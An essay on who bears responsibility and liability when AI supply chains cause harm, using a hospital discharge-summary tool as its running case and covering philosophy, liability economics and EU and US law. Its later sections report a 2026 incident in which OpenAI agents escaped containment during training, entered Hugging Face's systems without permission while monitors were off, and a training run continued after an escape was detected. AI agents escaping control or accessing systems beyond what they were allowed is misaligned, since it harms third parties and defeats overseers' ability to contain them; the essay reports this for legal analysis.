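If the check also stopped 2% of good drafts, it would add about 21 false alarms a week to the ten real ones, and doctors might begin to dismiss its warnings without looking. The FDA lists automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, among the things to test in a generative AI device. Doctors who have seen months of good drafts may read the next one less carefully, so they could catch a smaller share of errors just when an update makes their review more necessary.

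RobotCorp could not wait for injuries before it stopped using its coding agent, so it could not rely on counting failures. To protect workers if a robot arm strikes them, it would need a safeguard that works without the agent's code, such as a separate circuit that cuts power to the arm when it meets too much resistance. That circuit could limit the force of a blow even if all the agent's code were wrong. It would not stop the arm from dropping what it was carrying, so RobotCorp would need another precaution for that.

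## Whether responsibility for harm should follow control

Some bad drafts will get past the firm's checks and the doctor who reviews them. Suppose a summary leaves out a woman's blood thinner, a hospital doctor signs it, her family doctor stops the prescription, and she has a stroke. Everyone in the chain had only partial control over that summary. If responsibility depends on control, each of them can use the control they lacked as an excuse.

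### Blame, duty and payment

The word "responsible" can refer to three different things:

- Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame.
- A duty to prevent harm concerns who has to act before anyone gets hurt.
- Liability concerns who has to pay afterwards.

A party can have one kind of responsibility without the others. An engineer at the host may have followed every procedure and deserve no blame for an update that made the summaries omit medicines, but her employer may still owe the patient money. The hospital has a duty to train its doctors on the tool even in a year when every summary is perfect. An insurer pays even though it did nothing wrong.

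Control matters in different ways to duties, compensation and blame. A duty makes sense only if its holder can carry it out, so it makes no sense to require the host to make sure that doctors read their drafts. A company with the money can pay compensation for an accident it had no control over. Control seems to matter most for blame.

### The control principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines the "Control Principle" as the idea that we can fairly judge people for something only to the extent that it depended on things within their control. For example, if a woman steps on your toes because somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her once you know about the push. A 2023 article on the American Philosophical Association's blog describes a common view that, to be responsible, people must also have been in a position to know what they were doing.

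If responsibility follows control, two people deserve the same judgement when only luck separates them. Suppose two doctors at different hospitals each sign a draft without reading it. One draft is complete, and the other omits a blood thinner the patient needs. Neither doctor controlled which draft she got, so by this principle they are equally blameworthy, though philosophers still dispute that conclusion. But only one hospital has a patient to compensate, so liability depends on luck even if blame does not.

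If people were responsible only for what they control, almost no one would be responsible for anything. The philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that luck shapes people's circumstances and characters as well as the results of their actions, leaving hardly anything to judge them for. Every company in an AI supply chain could likewise trace a harm back to something outside its control.

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that someone is responsible for an action, even if she had no alternative, if it came from her own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. They also trace responsibility back to earlier decisions. A drunk driver may no longer be able to control the car, but he could control his decision to drink. On this view, a hospital that cannot control what the model writes may still have to answer for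 its earlier decision to use it.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. An operating manual normally gives a machine's operator control by describing what the machine will do. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold may do things that no manual describes.

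One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that adapts to traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what they do.

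The argument is weaker for the discharge tool. Its model does not keep learning on the ward, so when the tool's behaviour changes, somebody has usually changed the model, the software or the notes. The tool is still hard to predict, so part of the problem remains. Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. If they are separate, someone may still owe compensation even when nobody is to blame. He notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

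A more direct reply is that people control the choice to rely on a part they do not control. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* also uses the example of lifts, which had human operators about a hundred years ago. When automation replaced the operators, liability moved to the manufacturer for faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, or the passenger for misuse. Those lifts followed fixed instructions, so the comparison does not fully answer Matthias. But the maker of his adaptive lift chose to sell a machine that learns by making mistakes, and the owner chose to install it. Matthias accepts that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers.

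This reply works only for people who had a real choice and knew roughly what they were choosing. The firm accepted the risk that the host would replace the model if the terms it signed allowed this at any time, but not if the host promised to keep the March version and secretly broke the promise. The ward doctor may have had no choice about using the tool, and the patient may not know that it exists. A firm that tested its model carefully and kept a check and a fallback took a reasonable risk, and the stroke does not make its decision a bad one.

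### Five layers of human choice

Hilbert (2026), a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, extends this reply to the whole supply chain in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. He argues that a human decision lies behind everything a machine-learning system does, because engineers have to give it a goal before it can learn. He sorts these decisions into five layers, which fit the discharge tool roughly as follows.

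| Layer | Human choice | Who makes it for the discharge tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should optimise | Developer and its investors |
| 1. Training | Data, design and feedback | Developer |
| 2. Deployment | Application, users, instructions and safeguards | Firm and hospital |
| 3. Use | The particular request | Doctor, though the software sends the notes |
| 4. Duty of care | Watching for harm and correcting it | Doctor and hospital |

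At each layer, Hilbert asks whether a choice belongs to a particular party, whether that choice caused a kind of harm the party could have foreseen, and what share of the liability the party should bear. A party bears more responsibility the more specific its intention was and the more it knew or should have known.

He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way intends the result. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not any particular roll. That maker is still responsible for known dangers in those odds, although a clear warning may pass responsibility to the person who rolls. By this reasoning, a developer that knows its model leaves out medicines when it processes long notes can shift some responsibility by warning the firm.

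The framework answers Matthias fairly well, since people still decided to build and sell the system, even if it is unpredictable. It is less helpful for dividing responsibility for the stroke. Nobody intended the omission, so each party's share depends mostly on what it should have known. The host also has no layer of its own, and if its choices count as deployment, they share a layer with the firm's and the hospital's. Hilbert concedes that each company's share is difficult to prove when several build one system. He also discloses that he has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

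### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Unlike in Matthias's gap, where nobody has enough control, several people have some control and each can blame the others.

*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, describes Thompson's proposal to give other bodies responsibility for oversight and to assign conflicting responsibilities to different organisations. A hospital could apply the second idea by making sure the manager who has to save doctors' time does not also decide whether the tool is safe.

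For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged possible harms but often thought that preventing them was somebody else's job. One compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment and cannot stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels.

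Another engineer built translation demonstrations from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because others had written it, and he assumed the next engineer would know about biased translations. He placed the "final responsibility" on the client who deployed the service. Widder and Nafus point out that he played down his choice to use the framework and his chance to check it for problems. His control over that choice answers Matthias's argument, though he did not see the choice as one he controlled.

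Widder and Nafus blame modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the others. This saves a lot of effort but makes it easy not to think about what the other parts do. They object to ethics checklists that assume an engineer can see and control the whole system. They would rather base responsibility on the relationships people actually have. The developer of the discharge model could not foresee every stroke, but it could tell its customers about known failures and reply when a customer reported a new one.

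The interviews predate ChatGPT, and a sample of 27 people recruited partly through personal contacts cannot show how common these attitudes are. However, an earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), similarly found that developers left the main responsibility to the user, even though they were responsible in other ways.

### The doctor who signs

If every company passes responsibility down the chain, it ends up with the doctor. Her name is on the summary, and the developer's decisions are hidden behind an API. She could have typed the drug in, but she had little or no control over the things that made a mistake likely, such as the choice of model, the length of the notes and the number of drafts in her shift.

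Matthias considers having a human expert verify a machine's diagnoses and accept responsibility for them, but rejects this for a cancer-detection system meant for places without such an expert. The discharge tool has an expert, and the companies may be tempted to treat her signature as settling every question about responsibility.

It would be fairer to ask whether a careful doctor would have noticed the omission with the time and information the hospital gave her. If she knew the patient and had ten minutes for the draft, she deserves some of the blame. If she was a stand-in with 30 drafts to sign, more of it belongs to whoever planned the shift. Blaming her alone would also give the hospital and the companies less reason to fix problems that only they can fix.

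### Five bases for sharing responsibility

Adding three facts to the stroke case shows how the possible rules differ. The developer's tests had shown that the model loses medicines from long notes, but it had not told its customers. The firm had not written code to compare drafts with the prescribing record. The hospital had doubled the number of drafts each doctor had to review.

| Basis | Who would bear most | Main weakness |
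|---|---|---|
| Control | Unclear, since every party had some | Encourages companies to give control up |
| Knowledge | Developer | Encourages companies not to look for faults |
| Benefit | Hospital and firm, if they gain most | Ignores who could have prevented the harm |
| Ability to pay | Developer or host | Can punish a company for being large |
| Cheapest prevention | Firm | Needs estimates of what each precaution costs and achieves |

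If responsibility for harm followed control alone, a developer could escape it by publishing its model's weights and so giving up control of the model. The rule is more sensible if it also counts the developer's earlier control over the decision to publish, as Fischer and Ravizza's idea of tracing would. A rule based on knowledge has a similar loophole, because a company could avoid responsibility by not investigating, so that rule has to cover what the company should have found out.

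Companies near the end of the supply chain often have good reasons for not knowing about a system's risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that suppliers may keep information confidential or fail to notice a risk they have created, and that some risks appear only when the parts work together. Developers cannot foresee every use of a general model either. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) note that the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could not have foreseen. But they do not think developers should be exempt, because developers can still control the systems they release and a few developers supply everyone else.

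Sharing liability according to benefit seems fair, but it can put the cost on the wrong companies. If the hospital pays the firm $2 for each summary and the firm pays 10 cents of that for the model, sharing by revenue would give the companies behind the model 5% of the liability, which may be too little to make them change anything.

Assigning responsibility by ability to pay ensures that the patient is compensated, which the other bases do not. But if a large developer had to pay for every accident simply because it could afford to, it might ban medical uses of its model, and hospitals would then lose good tools as well as bad ones.

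The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, which often means placing the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. When a draft omits a medicine, that is probably the firm, which can write code once to compare drafts with the prescribing record. One extra minute of checking per draft would take the Groningen hospital's doctors nearly 18 hours every week. When a draft omits the clinical course, which ordinary code can't easily detect, the developer may be able to prevent the error most cheaply. Calabresi's approach can therefore make different companies responsible for two failures of the same tool.

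The party best placed to prevent a harm also has to know about the problem. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) wants companies and public bodies that use AI to have ways of reporting faults back up the chain to whoever can best fix them. He warns that small companies dealing directly with customers may lack the power, access or capability to address every risk.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. Combining these factors makes sense, but their weights should depend on the purpose. Control and knowledge are the best guides to blame. For liability, the ability to prevent harm matters more, with ability to pay as a fallback so that the patient is not left without compensation.

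### The arithmetic of shared liability

An example with invented figures shows why it matters who pays for harm. It leaves out the hospital, host and doctor. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $1,000,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $10,000. The developer can cut the chance by 0.6 percentage points for $2,000, for instance by training the model on longer notes. The firm, as integrator, can cut it by 0.3 points for $1,000 by adding a check.

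| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Integrator only | $1,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| Developer only | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Both | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |

If only the integrator is liable, it spends $1,000 to save $3,000 and the developer has nothing to gain from acting, so the total cost is $8,000. If only the developer is liable, the total is $6,000. Both precautions cost about $3,333 per percentage point of risk reduction, so neither company can prevent harm more cheaply. Making only one of them liable leaves the other with no reason to take its precaution.

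Let s be the share of the harm that the developer has to pay. Each company acts if its precaution saves it more than it costs:

developer acts if s × $6,000 > $2,000, so s must be above 1/3

integrator acts if (1 − s) × $3,000 > $1,000, so s must be below 2/3

If the share is anywhere between one third and two thirds, both companies act and the total cost falls to $4,000. A judge would not need to work out the exact share, because an even split is well inside that range. The 5% share from the revenue rule is far outside it.

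For some figures, no split of the harm would lead both parties to act. If the developer's precaution cost $4,000 and the integrator's cost $2,000, each would act only if it bore more than two thirds of the harm. Taking both precautions would still be cheapest overall, at $7,000, so the remedy would have to be a duty to take them, with a penalty for neglecting it.

The example also assumes that the two precautions prevent different accidents. If they mostly caught the same errors and together cut the chance of an accident by only 0.65 points, it would be cheapest for the developer to act alone.

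### Settling it by contract

The companies could reach the best result by bargaining, even if the law made the integrator pay for everything. The developer's precaution costs $2,000 and would save the integrator $6,000 in expected liability. If the integrator paid the developer an amount between those two figures to take the precaution, both would be better off, and the total cost would fall to $4,000. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing and both sides know the facts, the law's initial assignment of liability affects who ends up richer but not which precautions people take. The companies could also agree that the developer will cover half of any claim.

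Hidden information can prevent such a deal. The integrator usually cannot see whether the developer has done the extra work, so a developer paid a flat fee might keep the money and do nothing. If the developer had to cover half of any claim, it would have a reason to do the work, but the two companies would then have to agree on whether the model caused the omission, and the developer may hold most of the evidence.

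The integrator may also doubt that the precaution works. Suppose it thinks that one developer in ten can cut the chance by 0.6 points and the other nine by only 0.1. The precaution is then worth $1,500 to it on average (0.1 × $6,000 + 0.9 × $1,000), so it will refuse to pay $2,000, even to the developer whose precaution is worth $6,000.

Unequal bargaining power need not prevent a deal, since a developer in a stronger position could charge $5,900 and still do the work. But a large supplier rarely negotiates with a small customer, and its standard terms may leave the customer with all the risk. A change to the model also helps every customer at once. If it cost $2 million and saved each of 1,000 firms $6,000, the total savings would be three times the cost, but no single firm would pay for it, and each might wait for the others to do so. A developer that bore at least a third of the 1,000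 firms' combined losses would have its own reason to pay. AI supply chains are concentrated around a few important providers, which makes this harder because some of them may become "too big to fail", as a review in the legal journal Jotwell puts it.

A firm that is too poor to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to be careful. If the integrator has only $200,000, it can lose no more than that. Its own precaution would cost $1,000 and save it $600 (0.3% of $200,000), while the developer's would cost $2,000 and save the integrator $1,200. The integrator would buy neither, and the total cost would stay at $10,000, of which $8,000 would fall on patients. It would need about $333,000 before either precaution was worth buying.

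Patients are also not parties to the contract, and the companies bargain over the compensation they expect to pay, which may be less than the harm. If only one injured patient in four won compensation, the integrator would value the developer's precaution at $1,500 and its own at $750, and again neither company would take its precaution.

Insurance can protect patients when a firm can't afford to compensate them, and it encourages care if careful firms pay lower premiums. Hilbert suggests shared funds for cases where nobody can prove which company caused the harm, and cites the pool that insures nuclear operators and a US tax on vaccine doses that pays for injuries. Such a fund would pay the stroke patient sooner than a lawsuit. But if every company contributed the same amount, careful developers would not pay less.

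### How a weak rule can backfire

A regulator could skip the bargaining and require a minimum level of safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to study what happens when such a rule covers only one company. In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The developer brings the product to safety level a, at a cost of a². The integrator then raises it to level b, at a cost of (b − a)². The finished product earns revenue equal to b, which the two companies share. With an even split, their profits are:

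developer's profit = b/2 − a²

integrator's profit = b/2 − (b − a)²

The developer moves first and can predict the integrator's response. The results for an even split are:

| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Integrator must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and integrator 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

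A minimum safety level of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than the 0.50 it would have reached with no rule. The developer knows that the integrator must meet the minimum, alone if necessary, and would still make a small profit. The developer therefore spends nothing on safety, and the integrator loses nearly all its profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak rule on the integrator alone will lower safety unless one company takes all the revenue. A wider range of rules has this effect when the developer takes a larger share. Rules do not lower safety if the minimum they set is at or above the level that the companies would have reached without a rule.

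Minimum safety levels for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Without rules, the developer could promise to reach 0.5 and the integrator to reach 1. But once the developer had paid for its part, the integrator would earn more by stopping at 0.75, and the developer would end up with less than if it had made no promise. The developer can foresee this, so it does not do its part. The rules make both promises believable, as could an enforceable contract if a court could measure safety. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

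The model is theoretical and uses no data from real companies. It assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that regulators can measure safety and always punish violations. A developer with hundreds of millions of other users is unlikely to cut its safety work because one country set a low standard for discharge tools. The effect is more plausible for a specialist developer that sells mainly to makers of hospital software, since most of its customers would have to meet the standard whether or not the developer helped them.

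## How the law divides liability along the supply chain

The EU divides responsibility for harm from AI mainly through two laws. The AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before anyone gets hurt, and regulators can fine companies that neglect them. The Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into their own law, determines who compensates a person injured by a defective product. In the United States, most of the law comes from state courts and statutes, and Congress was still debating AI liability in autumn 2026.

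### Who counts as the provider

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on the "provider". According to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its professional work. The firm behind the discharge tool is therefore the provider of a system, the company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the hospital is a deployer.

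The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, or because its makers intend it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the courts. The discharge tool might qualify if regulators treated it as a medical device that needs outside approval, which is debatable for software that drafts text for a doctor to check. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

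The role of provider can pass from one company to another. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the text as amended in July 2026, sets out three ways for a company to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A hospital group that resold another company's diagnostic software under its own brand would do this, although the two could divide the duties differently by contract.
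- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital would do this if it set up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first, because emergency triage is on the Act's list.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one. The July amendments require the original provider to supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, describe the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. An integrator would want much the same things from a component safety case.

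However, an original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a company whose customer ignores a sensible warning. But a developer could put this prohibition in its standard terms, watch hospitals ignore it, and have no duty to tell them what it knows.

Under a different paragraph, a firm that builds its own high-risk product on somebody else's model must agree in writing with the supplier on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights. A developer that publishes its weights probably could not reach such an agreement with everyone who downloads them, except perhaps through the licence. The Commission's AI Office may publish standard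 contract terms, but nobody has to use them. A small firm therefore gets a legal reason to ask for the developer's test results but no extra bargaining power, and the developer can decline to sell to it.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rules based on providers' disclosures can deal with responsibility spread across so many companies. A separate duty in the Act helps somewhat by requiring providers of general-purpose models, since August 2025, to give companies that build on their models documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, whether or not the resulting product is high-risk. Most open-source models are exempt.

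### Retraining someone else's model

The Act does not settle who is responsible when a company retrains a general-purpose model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The company's duties then cover only its own changes.

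The small firm could retrain an open-weight model on thousands of discharge summaries and stay far below the threshold. Computing is fairly easy to measure, but it doesn't reliably show how much a model's behaviour has changed. The training that removed the refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss almost certainly used far less than a third of the original computing, yet it made the model willing to give harmful help. The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork but misses some of the modifications that matter most.

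### Manufacturer's control in product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (changed from 9 December by a correction in May 2026). It explicitly covers software, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) points to a recital that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that this defect caused the injury.

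The directive defines "manufacturer's control" much more broadly than the five powers suggest. A manufacturer has control over a component or update that it supplies itself or that another company supplies with its consent. It also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through someone else.

Suppose the firm has accepted terms that let the host replace the model at any time. The firm has no practical control over a replacement because it cannot stop one, but it has probably consented to the change, which puts the new model within its control in law. The case is harder if the host promised to keep the March version and secretly replaced it. The firm did not consent to that change, but a court might still find that the firm had control because it could update its own software.

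The definition matters because a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected digital service within the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A firm can therefore be liable for moving to a new model that turns out worse, or for staying with a pinned model that has a known weakness. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was in its control.

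Under these rules, a company cannot avoid liability simply by handing control to its suppliers, as it could if liability followed actual control. But a small firm may have to pay for decisions it could neither see nor prevent.

### Components, joint liability and open source

The developer can be liable too. Under the European Union's directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the manufacturer agreed to the component's use and the component made the product defective. The component's maker can avoid liability by proving that the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions caused the defect. For instance, a developer might argue that the firm sent 80 pages of notes to a model whose documentation recommended no more than 50.

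The host may also count as a component maker, because components include digital services without which the product could not perform one of its functions. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces the reasoning behind the 2022 draft, gives the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. Running the model for the discharge tool fits that description well, though no court has yet had the chance to rule on this. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, if a hospital connected another company's software to the tool without the firm's consent, the maker of that software would be liable for the software's defects, provided the software is a product in its own right.

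When several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and none can limit its liability to her by contract. A third party's mistake does not reduce what they owe her, so the firm could not pay less because a doctor had signed the draft without reading it. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. However, the directive allows small software suppliers to have their customers agree in advance not to seek contributions from them. Without this exception, a start-up might find nobody willing to risk letting it supply a part for a large company's product, or might be unable to afford the insurance.

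The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a small model for free is not liable under it. A company that publishes weights to win customers for its paid services would find it harder to claim this exemption. If the firm built the volunteer's model into a product it sells, the firm would be liable for the model's defects, and the patient would have one fewer party to sue.

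### A proposal to follow control

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed tying liability more closely to control. It distinguished a "frontend operator", which decides to use a technology and benefits from it, from a "backend operator", which continuously defines the technology's features and supports it. For technologies that operate in public spaces and can typically cause serious harm, the operator with more control over the risk would be liable even without fault. In most of the discharge tool's failures, the hospital would be the frontend operator, and the firm, the host or the developer could be the backend operator.

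The proposal is attractive because it puts the cost on whoever can do most to prevent the harm. But the patient would have to find out who had more control before she knew whom to sue, and the companies hold most of that information. Her case might also fall outside the rule, since the group was thinking of things like drones and self-driving vehicles. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a version that avoided the first problem by making all operators of high-risk systems jointly liable.

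The EU adopted neither version. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The hospital's liability for how it used the tool therefore still depends on each country's negligence and medical law.

### Component makers in American law

American courts have long had to decide when the maker of a part should pay for an injury caused by the finished product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. A company that only sells a sound bolt is therefore not liable when someone uses it to build a defective ladder.

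This rule follows control fairly closely, because a supplier that helps design the finished product is liable for the design. It is harder to apply to a language model, because there is no settled idea of what makes one defective. A model that loses details from long documents may be good enough to summarise meetings but dangerous on a surgical ward. If a patient were harmed, the developer would say it sold a sound general tool, and the patient's lawyers would say a developer that knew about the weakness should at least have warned its customers.

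*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a model's supplier could face such a claim. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who used the company's chatbots, took his own life in 2024. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology and cloud computing to the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including claims that Google was liable as a component maker because it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, and that it had aided and abetted the harm. Google denied any part in designing or running the app.

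The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. The ruling establishes only that a company accused of this much involvement can face a trial over someone else's product. A developer that sells API access to thousands of customers on standard terms is in a stronger legal position than Google was.

The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. This distinction could make a claim harder for the stroke patient, because the fault in her summary is in the text. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia strictly liable to two readers who had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. But the court set that case apart from earlier ones that had treated aeronautical charts as products.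 A discharge summary seems closer to a chart, because it is a technical document that other people act on.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) recounts how Air Canada made much the same argument about its website's chatbot before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 and lost. Under AB 316, defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame each other, so a firm that uses a model could blame the company that trained it.

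### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The case may show whether a state can enforce safety precautions against a developer without relying on product liability. It will probably not show how a court would divide liability among several companies, because OpenAI held nearly all the power over the agents involved.

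California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safety practices and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, because the potential harm to a large number of people outweighs the social value of the tests. The complaint also cites an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. It alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

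California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count far more violations, but the orders and the surrender of profits are likely to matter more than the penalties.

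The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is a weak defence to a claim about OpenAI's own precautions, though it may persuade people that the industry needs common rules. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

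### Proposals in Congress

Senators have proposed several ways to make developers accountable. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could make some developers safer while removing state rules such as AB 316.

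Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, prefers liability. At a hearing on 30 September he argued that makers of AI should face the same product liability as other manufacturers, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. The next day he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill deals only with hacking. As MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes it, it separates two roles:

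- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.
- Developers would be liable, in criminal as well as civil law, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

The phrase "had reason to know" is important, because it means a developer could not protect itself by declining to test its agents.

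Two Democratic proposals followed on 7 October. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A month later, Dickinson Wright found that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents. The Senate proposals concentrate on hacking and catastrophe, so they would do little for a patient harmed by an ordinary omission.

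### Weil's case for strict liability

Most claims against AI companies in the United States still depend on proving negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Lawyers disagree about how foreseeable AI errors are. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues, mainly from Australian and British cases, that an agent's known unpredictability makes harm more foreseeable. Courts there ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it would come about. That seems right for the discharge tool, since everyone involved knows that language models leave things out.

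Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would avoid the question for the most advanced systems. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, he first supposes that an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to do well in an internal exercise. OpenAI would be liable for the employee's conduct even if it had hired, trained and instructed him carefully. The law does not treat AI systems as employees, so Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent. There is no agreed standard of reasonable care for training and containing such a model, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence.

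Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same legal category as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. People who do these things are liable for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they were, because care cannot remove the danger. His main evidence is that OpenAI's precautions failed even though they were not obviously careless.

Weil wrote this within days of OpenAI's admission. Later reports showed that OpenAI had left its monitors off during the tests and had missed warning signs in May. An ordinary negligence claim therefore looks stronger now than it did to Weil, and the incident is a weaker example of harm that persists despite reasonable care. His point about the difficulty of proof still holds, since the public learned these facts only because OpenAI chose to publish them and to let investigators in.

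The main objection to strict liability is that it could expose companies to losses they cannot manage. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that if deployers had to pay regardless of fault, without the means to trace, limit and insure the risk, they might not use agents at all. The paper proposes a legal registry that would help with this, so the argument supports its own proposal, but the concern is reasonable. Developers are usually richer than deployers, but they would face claims from many more people.

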